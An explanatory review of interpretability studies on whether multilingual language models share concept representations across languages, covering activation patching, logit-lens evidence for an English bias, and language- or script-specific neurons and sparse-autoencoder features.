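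A separate model scored how close each definition was in meaning to the one in BabelNet. In English, French and Chinese, the patched model's definitions were about as close to BabelNet's as those it wrote for the ordinary word, and sometimes closer. Averaging over languages worked slightly better than patching from a single language. Whether the averaged activations came from translation prompts or definition prompts made little difference, so the representation of the concept doesn't seem to be specific to translation.

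This is better evidence about content than about language. The similarity model gives high scores to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so a good definition in the wrong language might also score well.

### When do shared concepts appear in training?

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the same averaging method to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. Checkpoints are copies of the model that its developers saved during training. In their illustration, the prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt), and a patch for MILL makes the model write "moulin" instead.

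Körner and colleagues also made the test harder by building 256 pairs of concepts from a collection of human translations that includes abstract and rare words, although they kept only the nouns. Dumas and colleagues had used easily pictured words from a list of 200. Körner and colleagues scored the whole word, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. Their main patch was an average over prompts that excluded English and both target languages, which avoids the earlier study's overlap with Chinese. For a French-to-English target, the average covered 42 other language pairs.

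At most checkpoints and for most target language pairs, the model was at least as accurate with this patch as when it translated the source concept normally. Körner and colleagues take this as strong evidence that shared concept spaces arise early in training. The very first checkpoints are less informative because much of the model's output with the patch was gibberish, and two methods that both fail will have similar accuracy.

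The researchers also compared the multilingual average with a patch from a prompt that only copies an English word. About half of EuroLLM's training text was in English for most of its training, so if the model had first built English concepts and later connected other languages to them, the English patch should have been clearly more accurate early in training. When the output language was English, it was the most accurate patch at first, but the multilingual average was close. For Russian and Chinese output, the English patch was no better than the average and sometimes worse. This makes it unlikely that the model had separate concepts for each language for long.

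Patching itself can lower accuracy. When the source and target prompts used the same language pair, patching in the source concept gave accuracy equal to or lower than ordinary translation, especially for languages with little training data. Körner and colleagues suspect that some information about the target concept remains elsewhere in the prompt. Patching in the multilingual average still worked well.

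### Some languages and words fit better than others

The multilingual patch helped most when the output language was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, which is also the order of their shares in the training text. The input language of the target prompt mattered much less than in ordinary translation. EuroLLM's training data contains no Swahili, and without the patch the model mostly fails to translate Swahili words. The patch supplies the concept, so the model only has to express it in the output language. Körner and colleagues conclude that languages differ in how well they align with the shared concept space.

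Patching also worked better for common words than for rare ones. When the output language was English, the model translated most frequent concepts correctly from early on, but with the patch it almost never got some of the rarer ones right. For the rarest concepts in French-to-English and Spanish-to-English prompts, the model made more errors with patching than in ordinary translation. An average over all concepts hides this difference, and a model could have a shared representation of BOOK without having one for every noun.

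Alignment seemed to improve in the last tenth of training, when the developers added translations that connect many languages directly. Earlier translations had mostly gone through English. With the patch, exact translations became more common, while the number of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues think the new translations helped, but the developers also raised the share of books, Wikipedia and other high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%, so the cause isn't certain.

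Results from two larger models partly support these findings. In Apertus 8B, whose training text covers 1,811 languages, the multilingual patch already worked at the first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. But that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, compared with roughly 48 billion for EuroLLM, so it can't show how early the shared space appeared. OLMo-2 7B was trained on English text that probably included other languages by accident. The multilingual patch also worked in this model, though less well than in the other two, and it improved as training went on.

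### Right answers for a different reason

Native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian labelled the patched EuroLLM's answers, with separate labels for synonyms, wrong grammatical forms, broader terms such as "drink" for "liquor", and related concepts such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer". More answers were partly right than completely wrong, so patches that fail an exact-match test can still move the output to roughly the right meaning.

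The labels and the ordinary translations also showed that some of the improvement from patching had little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the dataset expected "attorney". Without the patch, the model answered "avocado". With the patch, it answered "attorney", because the words for a lawyer in most other languages don't also mean an avocado. Similarly, the patch changed the model's translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow".

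Without patching, the model also tended to copy words that exist in both languages, leaving the French "tour" as "tour" in English. It wrote the expected "tower" when patched with an activation averaged over Finnish, Polish and Chinese prompts, which gave it no French spelling to copy.

Dumas and colleagues found their increase by comparing the average with a patch from one German word, and a German word can be ambiguous too. Their control repeated the same word in every prompt, so it couldn't detect an improvement that came from resolving the word's meaning. The size of the increase is therefore a poor measure of how language-neutral a representation is.

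The ambiguous words are still consistent with sharing. The model can produce the lawyer sense only if the activations from several languages combine into something it can turn into "attorney", and representations with nothing in common wouldn't combine that way.

### What averaging can't rule out

Dumas and colleagues set the additive hypothesis against a strongly entangled one, but a model can be partly additive. The first section described this case with an extra term for whatever belongs to one concept in one language:

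zᵢ = z_C + z_Lᵢ + z_CLᵢ

Averaging preserves z_C here too. If the extra terms for different languages have the same length s and point in unrelated directions, the length of their average is about

s / √k

For five languages, that is about 0.45s. Averaging shrinks the language-specific part by more than half and leaves the concept at full strength, so a partly entangled model could translate the average better than any single activation. The improvement is therefore compatible with substantial entanglement. In fact, if the additive formula held exactly and the model represented every word perfectly, the concept would contain no errors for averaging to remove.

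The experiment shows that languages share enough of a concept's representation for the model to translate it. They may not share all of it, and the model may still rely on any language-specific part in ordinary use. Dumas and colleagues say that finer tests are needed to see whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways.

Languages could also have separate representations with the same internal structure, related by a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) looks for such a relation between models that were each trained on a single language. It patches the activation for a country from an English model into a model of another language, with and without a rotation, and checks whether the probability of that country's capital goes up. Dumas and colleagues' patches worked without a rotation, so the languages inside one model must use at least partly the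 same directions for a concept. If each language used a very different rotation, averaging the activations would largely cancel them out.

A shared representation also doesn't have to be neutral between languages. Wendler and Veselovsky (2024) argue in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that Llama 2's concept space lies closer to English than to other languages. An average over languages could work just as well in such a space as in a neutral one.

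A student project at the Hungarian university ELTE tested the additive formula more literally. Sándor (2025), in *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, reproduced the last-token experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with Russian in place of Chinese. He then averaged last-token activations over many concepts to get a vector for each output language, and over languages to get a vector for each concept. Subtracting one vector and adding another changed the language or the concept, and he could change both in the same run. However, he found no clear separate subspaces for the language vectors and the concept vectors. The search had little data (123 concepts and 13 languages), and the slides aren't peer-reviewed. Still, a representation can behave additively without having the orthogonal structure of the strict hypothesis.

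The choice of words and the simplicity of the task also limit the conclusions. Both translation studies used nouns, and those in Dumas and colleagues' study named things that can be drawn. Verbs, function words and abstract terms may differ more between languages. Translating a single word also involves far less than writing a paragraph.

The averaging method also can't easily handle culture-bound words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", which Dumas and colleagues left out. Averaging a concept over five languages requires a word for it in each. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the internal vectors of multilingual models can be used to distinguish words that have a single-word equivalent in another language from words that don't. The definition test would suit words without an equivalent better, since it doesn't need one in the output language. A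 researcher could patch "Waldeinsamkeit" from a German prompt into an English one and see whether the model describes the feeling of being alone in the woods or just loneliness.

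## Is the shared representation neutral between languages, or is it English?

A representation shared between languages can still be closer to one of them than to the others. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens. Llama 2's representation of FLOWER might therefore be closer to "flower" than to the French "fleur" or the Chinese "花", and a translation from French to Chinese might pass through something like English. Wendler and Veselovsky looked for this intermediate step.

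### From "fleur" to "花" by way of "flower"

One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then breaks off at

Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

The prompt contains no English. Here "中文" means "Chinese" and the right continuation is "花" ("flower"). Wendler and Veselovsky applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and recorded the probabilities of "花" and "flower". They chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly.

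Neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it, and rose steeply in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama 2 showed this pattern. It also appeared when the output language was German, French or Russian, and when the task was to fill in a missing word. The word in the input language had no probability at any layer, so the middle layers weren't simply repeating "fleur". Mistral 7B showed the same pattern in a brief check, but otherwise the result is limited to Llama 2 and single words.

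Even when the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of the English version rose first in most languages. Chinese was an exception, with the probability of the Chinese word rising as early as that of the English one. Wendler and Veselovsky suspect this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. However, Estonian behaved much like Chinese on this task, even though only one of their 99 Estonian words was a single token, so tokenisation can't be the whole explanation.

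It's tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates into English and back. Wendler and Veselovsky don't go that far, because the logit lens misses much of what an activation contains. They measured how closely an activation h lines up with the output vectors u_t, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those vectors line up with each other:

E(h)² = mean_t cos²(u_t, h) / mean_s,t cos²(u_s, u_t)

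They call E the token energy. In the 70B model it stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30% just as the top word switched from English to Chinese. So while "flower" was the top word, much of the activation pointed in directions that barely affect the next token, and the model could use those directions for context or for the output language. They interpret the middle layers as representing concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, English is a pivot in a semantic sense, but the model doesn't form English sentences internally.

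### What the logit lens can't distinguish

The logit lens always ranks vocabulary items, so even a concept that belongs to no language will have some word at the top. The top word depends on the output vectors as well as the activation. In the toy example below, the first number in each vector stands for FLOWER, the second for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and the third for anything that no output vector uses.

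| | Activation | Output vector of "flower" | Output vector of "花" | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral concept, uneven output vectors | (4, 0, 9) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 8 and 4 |
| English-leaning concept, even output vectors | (4, 2, 9) | (1.5, 1, 0) | (1.5, −1, 0) | 8 and 4 |

"Flower" scores 8 and "花" scores 4 in both models, so the lens can't distinguish the models. But the neutral model's activation contains no English. "Flower" scores higher in that model only because its output vector has a larger FLOWER component. The 9 doesn't affect either score, no matter how much later layers might depend on it.

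The softmax also exaggerates the preference. A lead of 4 makes "flower" about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as "花", so a moderate difference in geometry looks like almost pure English. If a later layer of the neutral model subtracts 5 from the second number, the scores become 3 for "flower" and 9 for "花", which makes "花" the top word. This would look like a translation from English, although the model has only added an output language to a concept that had none.

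The tuned lens, a trained version of the technique, wouldn't settle whether the shared representation is English. It learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it would tend to turn an intermediate "flower" into "花" even if the activation were English. Wendler and Veselovsky avoided it for this reason.

### Content words and function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make a stronger claim than Wendler and Veselovsky in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They argue that models choose the words that carry a sentence's meaning in a space shaped by English, whatever the input and output languages. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B, Gemma 2 27B and Aya 23 35B each write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

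In one example, Llama continues a French sentence about a boat sailing on calm water. The logit lens shows "water", "lake" and "sun" in the layers before the model writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it shows no English equivalent before "du" or "le". To see how general this is, Schut and colleagues had each model generate 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which has the most multilingual training data of the four. Nouns and verbs often had an English precursor, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did.

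A model that wrote everything in English first and then translated would also have English versions of the function words. Their absence fits a model that selects content in one space and builds the grammar in the output language. But part of the difference may come from the test, because function words have fewer exact equivalents across languages. French "du", for instance, is roughly "of the". The percentages also count only English equivalents, so they don't show how often a word from a third language would have appeared.

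The steering test doesn't depend on the logit lens. Schut and colleagues took 72 words, such as "animal", and made a topic vector for each from example sentences in one language. They steered the model with this vector and one for the desired output language as it continued an open-ended prompt. They counted a run as successful if it produced a coherent sentence containing the target word. English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

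But English vectors could also work better because they are more accurate. The words in the study average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German for Llama, and 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin for Mixtral. A model may form a cleaner representation of a word that is a single token and appears far more often in its training data. English vectors would then be the best estimates of a language-neutral direction. An English vector could also hardly make a model write about animals in Dutch unless the two languages shared some representation.

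Another of their experiments supports a shared representation. They blended the activations for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent in different proportions. The models' accuracy stayed between their accuracy in the two languages, and the main change was the language of the answer, as the additive hypothesis predicts. However, the models tended to answer in English.

Brinkmann and colleagues found shared features for grammar, which seems to conflict with the result on function words. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept without using it to generate text. The two studies also measure different things. A feature for plural nouns can respond to many languages while the model reads, even if it uses mechanisms specific to French to choose the article "le".

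### Numbers, code and colours

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied encoders) extends the idea beyond language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain links knowledge from sight, hearing and other senses. The hypothesis is that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their form, and that the words of its dominant language can partly describe this shared space.

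Wu and colleagues found that 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations had more similar activations than mismatched sentences did in Llama 2, Llama 3 and two other models, most clearly in the middle layers. They also ran the logit lens on Llama 3 with Chinese Wikipedia text. From about layer 17 to layer 31, English translations of the next word were more probable than the Chinese word itself. The pattern that Wendler and Veselovsky found with word lists therefore also appears in ordinary text.

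Inputs that aren't in any human language gave similar results. After the comma in the Python list "[1.0, 2.0,", the middle layers of Llama 2 favour the word "and", which an English speaker would say there but would be wrong in the program. In an addition expression, the English word for the next number is about as probable as the digit until around layer 25. When the image model LLaVA processes a plain red, green, blue or black picture, the vocabulary item closest to the representation of an image patch is the English name of its colour up to about 20% of the time.

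These cases illustrate the objection to the lens. A red patch isn't English, but the lens can only show it as a word because LLaVA has no vocabulary items for images. The word "red" might describe the representation well even if the model doesn't represent the patch as that word.

Wu and colleagues also found that when Llama 3 processed sentences in which someone acts, receives something or is acted on, the lens nearly always ranked "agent" above the names of the other roles, whichever role was correct. After they subtracted each word's average probability, the correct role ranked first. This adjustment removes a preference for a word that is there whatever the input, but it wouldn't remove the one in the toy example, where "flower" gets its extra score only when FLOWER is present.

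Wu and colleagues' interventions show that the model uses the common space. Given "4=1+", Llama normally writes "3". They added a vector made from English number words to push the answer down to "2", and at the right strength the model then wrote "+1" in over 90% of cases, which makes the sum correct. They also steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with "Good" and "Bad" or with the equivalent words in the language of the text. English worked about as well as the text's own language, so they didn't find the clear advantage for English that Schut and colleagues report. This may be partly because the topic test required a particular word to appear, whereas sentiment doesn't depend on any one word.

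### Models that learned from other languages

If the English in the middle layers came from a fixed flaw in the logit lens, it should appear in every model. Wu and colleagues therefore tested Baichuan-2, whose training text is mostly Chinese, and found the reverse of the Llama result. When the model processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words than to English ones.

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, while LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The researchers gave the models the same kinds of tasks that Wendler and Veselovsky had used, with 166 words in four languages.

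| Model | Training text | Middle layers through the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English | English |
| Baichuan-2 | mostly Chinese | Chinese |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | Japanese for Japanese and Chinese output, English for French output |
| BLOOM | many languages, fairly balanced | no clear language |

LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, and it favoured whichever was closer to the output language. Swallow didn't always favour the closer language. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese words were more probable when the output language was French, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't establish why. The preference also depended on the task. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the middle layers of CAT-Thinking, another Japanese model, favoured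 Japanese less than a Swallow model's did on science questions but slightly more on maths and programming.

The intermediate language may affect content as well as wording. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as which month the school year starts in Japan (April). The middle layers favoured answers that fit the culture of the intermediate language, and later layers moved towards the right one. It isn't obvious why a neutral concept with an English label would produce that early preference. But the set of questions was small, and the evidence again comes from the logit lens.

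The BLOOM row is the most informative in the table. The vocabulary items closest to BLOOM's middle-layer activations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but its activations for English sentences and their Chinese translations were more similar than those for mismatched pairs. A model can evidently have a common space even when the lens doesn't map it to meaningful words.

### Training with and without English

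Comparisons between existing models do not control for many differences, including the tokeniser and the amount of training. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own models. Four were small models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese web text. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest evenly. They trained a fifth model on equal parts of those four languages, with no English. They trained the tokenisers on balanced text.

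To find shared features, Harrasse and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of dictionary Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input to each MLP layer, turns it into a few active features, and uses them to reproduce the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Because one feature can contribute to several layers, the attribution graphs are much simpler than those built with a separate dictionary for each layer.

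They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which avoids the English-heavy dictionaries of some earlier work. Then they scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

H(f) = −(1 / log 5) Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active text samples that are in language l. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 1 if it is equally active in all five, and 0.43 if it is split evenly between two.

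With every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. So neither English nor a dominant language is necessary for features to become multilingual. These results show only that the same features activate in different languages.

Harrasse and colleagues call the common space an architectural property. That may be too strong, because they also trained four-layer models on translated children's stories, and every layer of those models had about the same score. Middle layers seem to become distinctly multilingual only when a model has a certain depth, or perhaps more varied training text. They also found the usual pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, but caution that much larger models may behave differently.

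Increasing the share of English in the training text still raised the overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones, from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%, which would be odd if they all relied on English features to represent meaning. The training mixture seems to shift the shared representation towards English rather than create it.

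In the attribution graphs, the features behind determiners were mostly specific to one language, which confirms Schut and colleagues' result on function words without relying on the logit lens. In some examples from the model trained on 90% English text, the late English features were missing, so even that model didn't always go through English.

The models shared features across languages but still performed best in English, even when the training text was balanced. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, updated its transcoder to match, and compared the features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that promote words of the target language became stronger. Performance in Arabic was also worse because the tokeniser broke its words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble.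 These problems are in how the models process input and produce output, so they could give English an advantage even if the concept features in the middle layers were neutral between languages.

### Neurons that become shared during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed the BLOOM models through training. For each of 200 meanings, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they looked for neurons whose activity predicts whether a sentence contains that meaning. They used sentences from English Wikipedia and machine translations of those sentences. They kept the 500 most predictive neurons for each meaning in each language.

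Early in training, the languages used largely different neurons. By the end, any two languages shared about a sixth of each language's 500 best neurons (an intersection over union of about 0.09). Most still differed between languages, and the shared ones were concentrated in the middle layers. Machine translation may make the sentences more alike than natural text would be, but the test used the same sentences throughout training, so translation can't explain the increase.

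Riemenschneider and Frank think limited capacity leads the model to compress separate copies of a meaning into one. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't vary the model's capacity while keeping everything else the same.

They then used the neurons to steer BLOOM-560M. They set the 500 earthquake neurons found in Spanish text to their typical values for that meaning and had the model write from only a start token. The model at 10,000 training steps wrote mostly in Spanish. At 400,000 steps, neurons found in the same way still made it write about earthquakes, but mostly in English. Steering with neurons found in Swahili text never produced Swahili.

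By the end of training, the best neurons for a meaning no longer determined the language. With no other cue, the model defaulted to English or Chinese, the two most common languages in its training text. This evidence of an English bias doesn't depend on the logit lens, although some Spanish in the prompt might have prevented the bias.

### Training data or measuring tool?

The training data determine which language shows up. The logit lens gives English for Llama 2 and Chinese for Baichuan-2, and further training on Japanese was enough to change the result for Swallow, so a fixed property of the lens could not produce these differences. The data also explain why BLOOM falls back on English and Chinese, and probably why the overlap with English grew in Harrasse and colleagues' models.

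The English words that seem to appear in a model's middle layers come more from the logit lens, the tool used to read those layers, than from the model itself. The lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, and the softmax turns one token's modest lead into near certainty. It produces colour names for images, and meaningless symbols for BLOOM, even though BLOOM's representations of different languages are demonstrably aligned. "Llama 2 thinks in English" is therefore a poor summary of the evidence, and Wendler and Veselovsky's phrase, concepts "biased toward English", is more accurate.

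The bias towards English could be in the concepts or in the output vectors. Training shapes both, so a model trained mostly on English could have neutral concepts but produce English words from them more easily. Several results suggest this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, multilingual features had stronger direct effects on English words, and Körner and colleagues found that an English patch was no better than a multilingual average for Russian or Chinese output. The best evidence that the concepts themselves are biased towards English is Schut and colleagues' steering test. Repeating it with words that have the same number of tokens in each language, and that the model handles equally well, would show how much of the English advantage remains.

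## Do language-specific features track the language or its script?

Under the additive hypothesis, part of each activation represents the language. Researchers looking for that part have found neurons and SAE features that are active almost exclusively on text in one language, but some of these may respond only to that language's script.

### How researchers find language-specific units

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, scored the neurons inside a model's MLP layers by how unevenly they respond to different languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted the score to SAE features. For each unit, meaning a neuron or a feature, the method measures p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the unit is active. It then divides these shares by their sum and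 takes the entropy of the result:

p′_k = p_k / Σ p_l

LAPE = −Σ p′_k ln p′_k

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens, 3% of English tokens and 3% of Chinese tokens. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.66, gives about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the entropy of these values is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the maximum score, ln 3, or about 1.10. Harrasse and colleagues used a rescaled version of the same entropy to measure sharing, but with LAPE researchers keep only the units with the lowest scores.

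Normalising discards how often a unit is active. A neuron with shares of 0.006, 0.0003 and 0.0003 also scores 0.37, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's share in at least one language to be among the top 5% of all such shares, a cutoff of 0.505 in Llama 2 70B. Of the neurons that pass, they keep the 1% with the lowest entropy. A neuron can count as specific to more than one language.

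SAE features are active so rarely that the same rule would set the threshold at 0.0007 and exclude almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues instead require a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. They also require its share in every other language to be less than half of its highest share. Across 15 languages, 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B passed, most of them in the middle and late layers.

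Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use the strength of a feature's activation instead of its frequency:

ν_L = μ_L − γ_L

Here μ_L is the feature's mean activation on text in language L, and γ_L is the average of its means in the other languages. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has a mean activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, and less than 1 on each of the six other languages. For Chinese, its γ is about 1.10, so its score is about 15.4. Deng and colleagues used translations of the same sentences in all ten languages, so the difference isn't due to topic. The Japanese value might come from the many characters Japanese shares with Chinese, but Korean and Thai also have higher values than the other six languages, and they have their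 own scripts.

Neither score shows why a unit prefers one language. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each of their features from the examples that activated it most. Many features in early layers respond to word endings and function words, and two English features in the last layer distinguish conversational text from formal text. But a Korean feature responds to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai one to the word "Thailand". These two features respond to subjects that come up mostly in one language. One Turkish-specific feature activates more strongly on verb endings in Romance languages than on Turkish text.

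### What happens without them

Deng and colleagues removed the two highest-scoring features for a language by directional ablation:

x′ = x − d̂ d̂ᵀx

This subtracts the part of the activation x along the feature's direction d̂, a vector of length 1. They then measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. In all three models, the loss increased much more for the target language than for the others, by an amount that varied widely between layers. They plot these increases but don't list the values.

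Gemma 2 2B predicted Japanese almost as well after its two main French features were removed, whichever layer they came from, but removing them from some layers made its predictions of Spanish much worse. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so it wasn't specific to French. In some layers, removing both French features increased the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

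Andrylie and colleagues do give numbers, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They suppressed all of a language's features in every layer at once by subtracting each feature's direction, scaled to a tenth of the feature's maximum activation.

| Features suppressed | Normal perplexity in that language | Increase in that language | Largest increase in another language |
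|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 61.5 | about 1,000 | 9.8 (Korean) |
| Portuguese | 28.3 | 484.0 | 11.0 (Turkish) |
| Korean | 40.3 | 103.1 | 3.7 (Turkish) |
| Thai | 16.1 | 100.8 | 10.7 (Turkish) |
| Hindi | 9.9 | 20.8 | 27.4 (Turkish) |
| Russian | 20.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 (Korean) |

The first four rows each show a clear effect on one language. Suppressing the Hindi features tripled perplexity in Hindi and raised it by less than half in Turkish. The absolute increase was larger in Turkish because perplexity in Hindi started much lower. The Russian features show no such specificity, since perplexity rose by about 5% in both Russian and Korean. Suppressing Portuguese neurons in the same way increased perplexity in Portuguese by only 4.0, so the SAE features isolated the language better.

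Adding the features instead of subtracting them had little effect on their own language but disrupted others. Adding the Portuguese features increased perplexity by 322.5 in Spanish, 140.9 in Italian and 88.8 in French, compared with 6.7 in German and 5.3 in English. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so these features can't respond to script alone. How closely the languages are related doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because perplexity rose by 128.8 in Turkish, which is unrelated to Portuguese.

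The same features can steer the output language. For each language and steering strength, Andrylie and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B write 100 texts from only a start token. Stronger steering made the target language appear more often but also made more of the texts incoherent. Their test for a change of language was lenient because it required only one meaningful word part from another language. In one example, the German features led the model to write a line of Python that prints a German sentence, with the code still in English.

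Suppressing one language's features can also affect other languages. XWinograd tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the Portuguese features in all layers, at twice the strength used for the table above. Accuracy fell from 66% to 52% in Portuguese and from 81% to 51% in English. When they left the outer layers unchanged, accuracy fell only to 79% in English and to 60% in Portuguese.

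Deng and colleagues used their features to choose which tokens to steer. An ordinary steering vector from French to Japanese changes every token, but theirs changes only tokens on which the main French features are active. They asked models to continue a text in a different language. In Llama-3.1-8B, their method raised the success rate for French output from 86.8% to 96.1% and lowered the loss on other languages from 3.5 to 2.7. But in Gemma 2 2B, the success rate for Chinese output fell from 84.7% to 71.9%. Later methods for switching the output language also have to deal with side effects on content.

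### Text that mixes languages

In Gemma 2 2B, the activation of a language-specific feature on a word depends partly on the language of the words before it. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences that end in a noun, then replaced the noun with its translation in other languages. The Spanish feature was weakly active on a French or Korean noun by itself and more active when the noun followed a Spanish sentence, though still less active than on a Spanish noun in the same place. The French and Korean features were less active on nouns in their own languages when those nouns followed Spanish words. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

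A Korean noun contains no Latin letters, so the Spanish feature can't just be detecting Latin letters in the current token. Deng and colleagues conclude that the features also represent the linguistic context. However, the preceding words were in Latin letters, and the feature could be responding to those. It could also represent the language the model expects to write next rather than the language of the input, which would fit the larger effect in deeper layers.

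Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting how many of each language's features were active. This method misclassified a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya, which also gave her name in Cyrillic, as Russian. One Russian feature in layer 10 was active on both the Cyrillic name and its German spelling, so it responds to names rather than specifically to Cyrillic or to the language of the sentence.

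The same method works well for languages that share an alphabet. In Gemma 2 2B it scored 0.985 for Spanish, 0.968 for French and 0.965 for Portuguese, on a measure where 1 means no mistakes. The features as a group therefore carry information beyond the script, but that information could be about spelling and common words, which also differ between these languages.

### Hindi in Latin letters

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) romanised text in languages including Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. That is, they rewrote it in Latin letters without changing the words or their order. They used a standard transliteration program to produce one version with accents and other marks on the letters, then removed the marks to make a second version.

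They then found language-associated units separately for each version, using LAPE for neurons and Andrylie and colleagues' method for SAE features, and compared the sets using Jaccard similarity (intersection over union). In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the units for a language's own script and those for its romanised form was typically below 0.3. Only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher overlap. Even the two romanised versions of Hindi, which differ only in their diacritics, activated largely different units.

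For all the romanised languages, the units had near-zero overlap with those for English, which is evidence against the change coming from a general preference for Latin text. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanised text has its own set of units, separate from those for the native script and for English.

Different scripts produce different tokens, so the early layers are bound to differ. Neuron overlap between scripts rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, which suggests some convergence after the model has processed the tokens, but SAE feature overlap stayed low at every layer. Verma and colleagues therefore argue that tokenisation isn't the whole explanation.

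Larger models showed the same separation. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the overlap with English was still near zero and the overlap with the native script was still low, although the latter was about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B. These two Llama models differ in more than size, so this isn't good evidence that overlap increases with scale, but it doesn't rule that out.

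### Could the model read the romanised text?

A model that can't understand romanised Hindi would process it differently, so Verma and colleagues gave the models eight example translations and prompted them to translate both versions of each text into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another model's activations to compare a translation with a reference, and higher scores are better.

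| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native script | Llama-3.2-1B, romanised | Llama-3-8B, native script | Llama-3-8B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

Verma and colleagues take the larger models' scores as proof that the models understand romanised text but still process it through different units. This is convincing for Russian, where Gemma-2-9B scored 0.72 on the romanised version and 0.76 on Cyrillic. It is much less convincing for Korean, and the main results for Hindi come from a model that could hardly translate romanised Hindi. Some of the separation in that model may only reflect its poor understanding of the romanised text.

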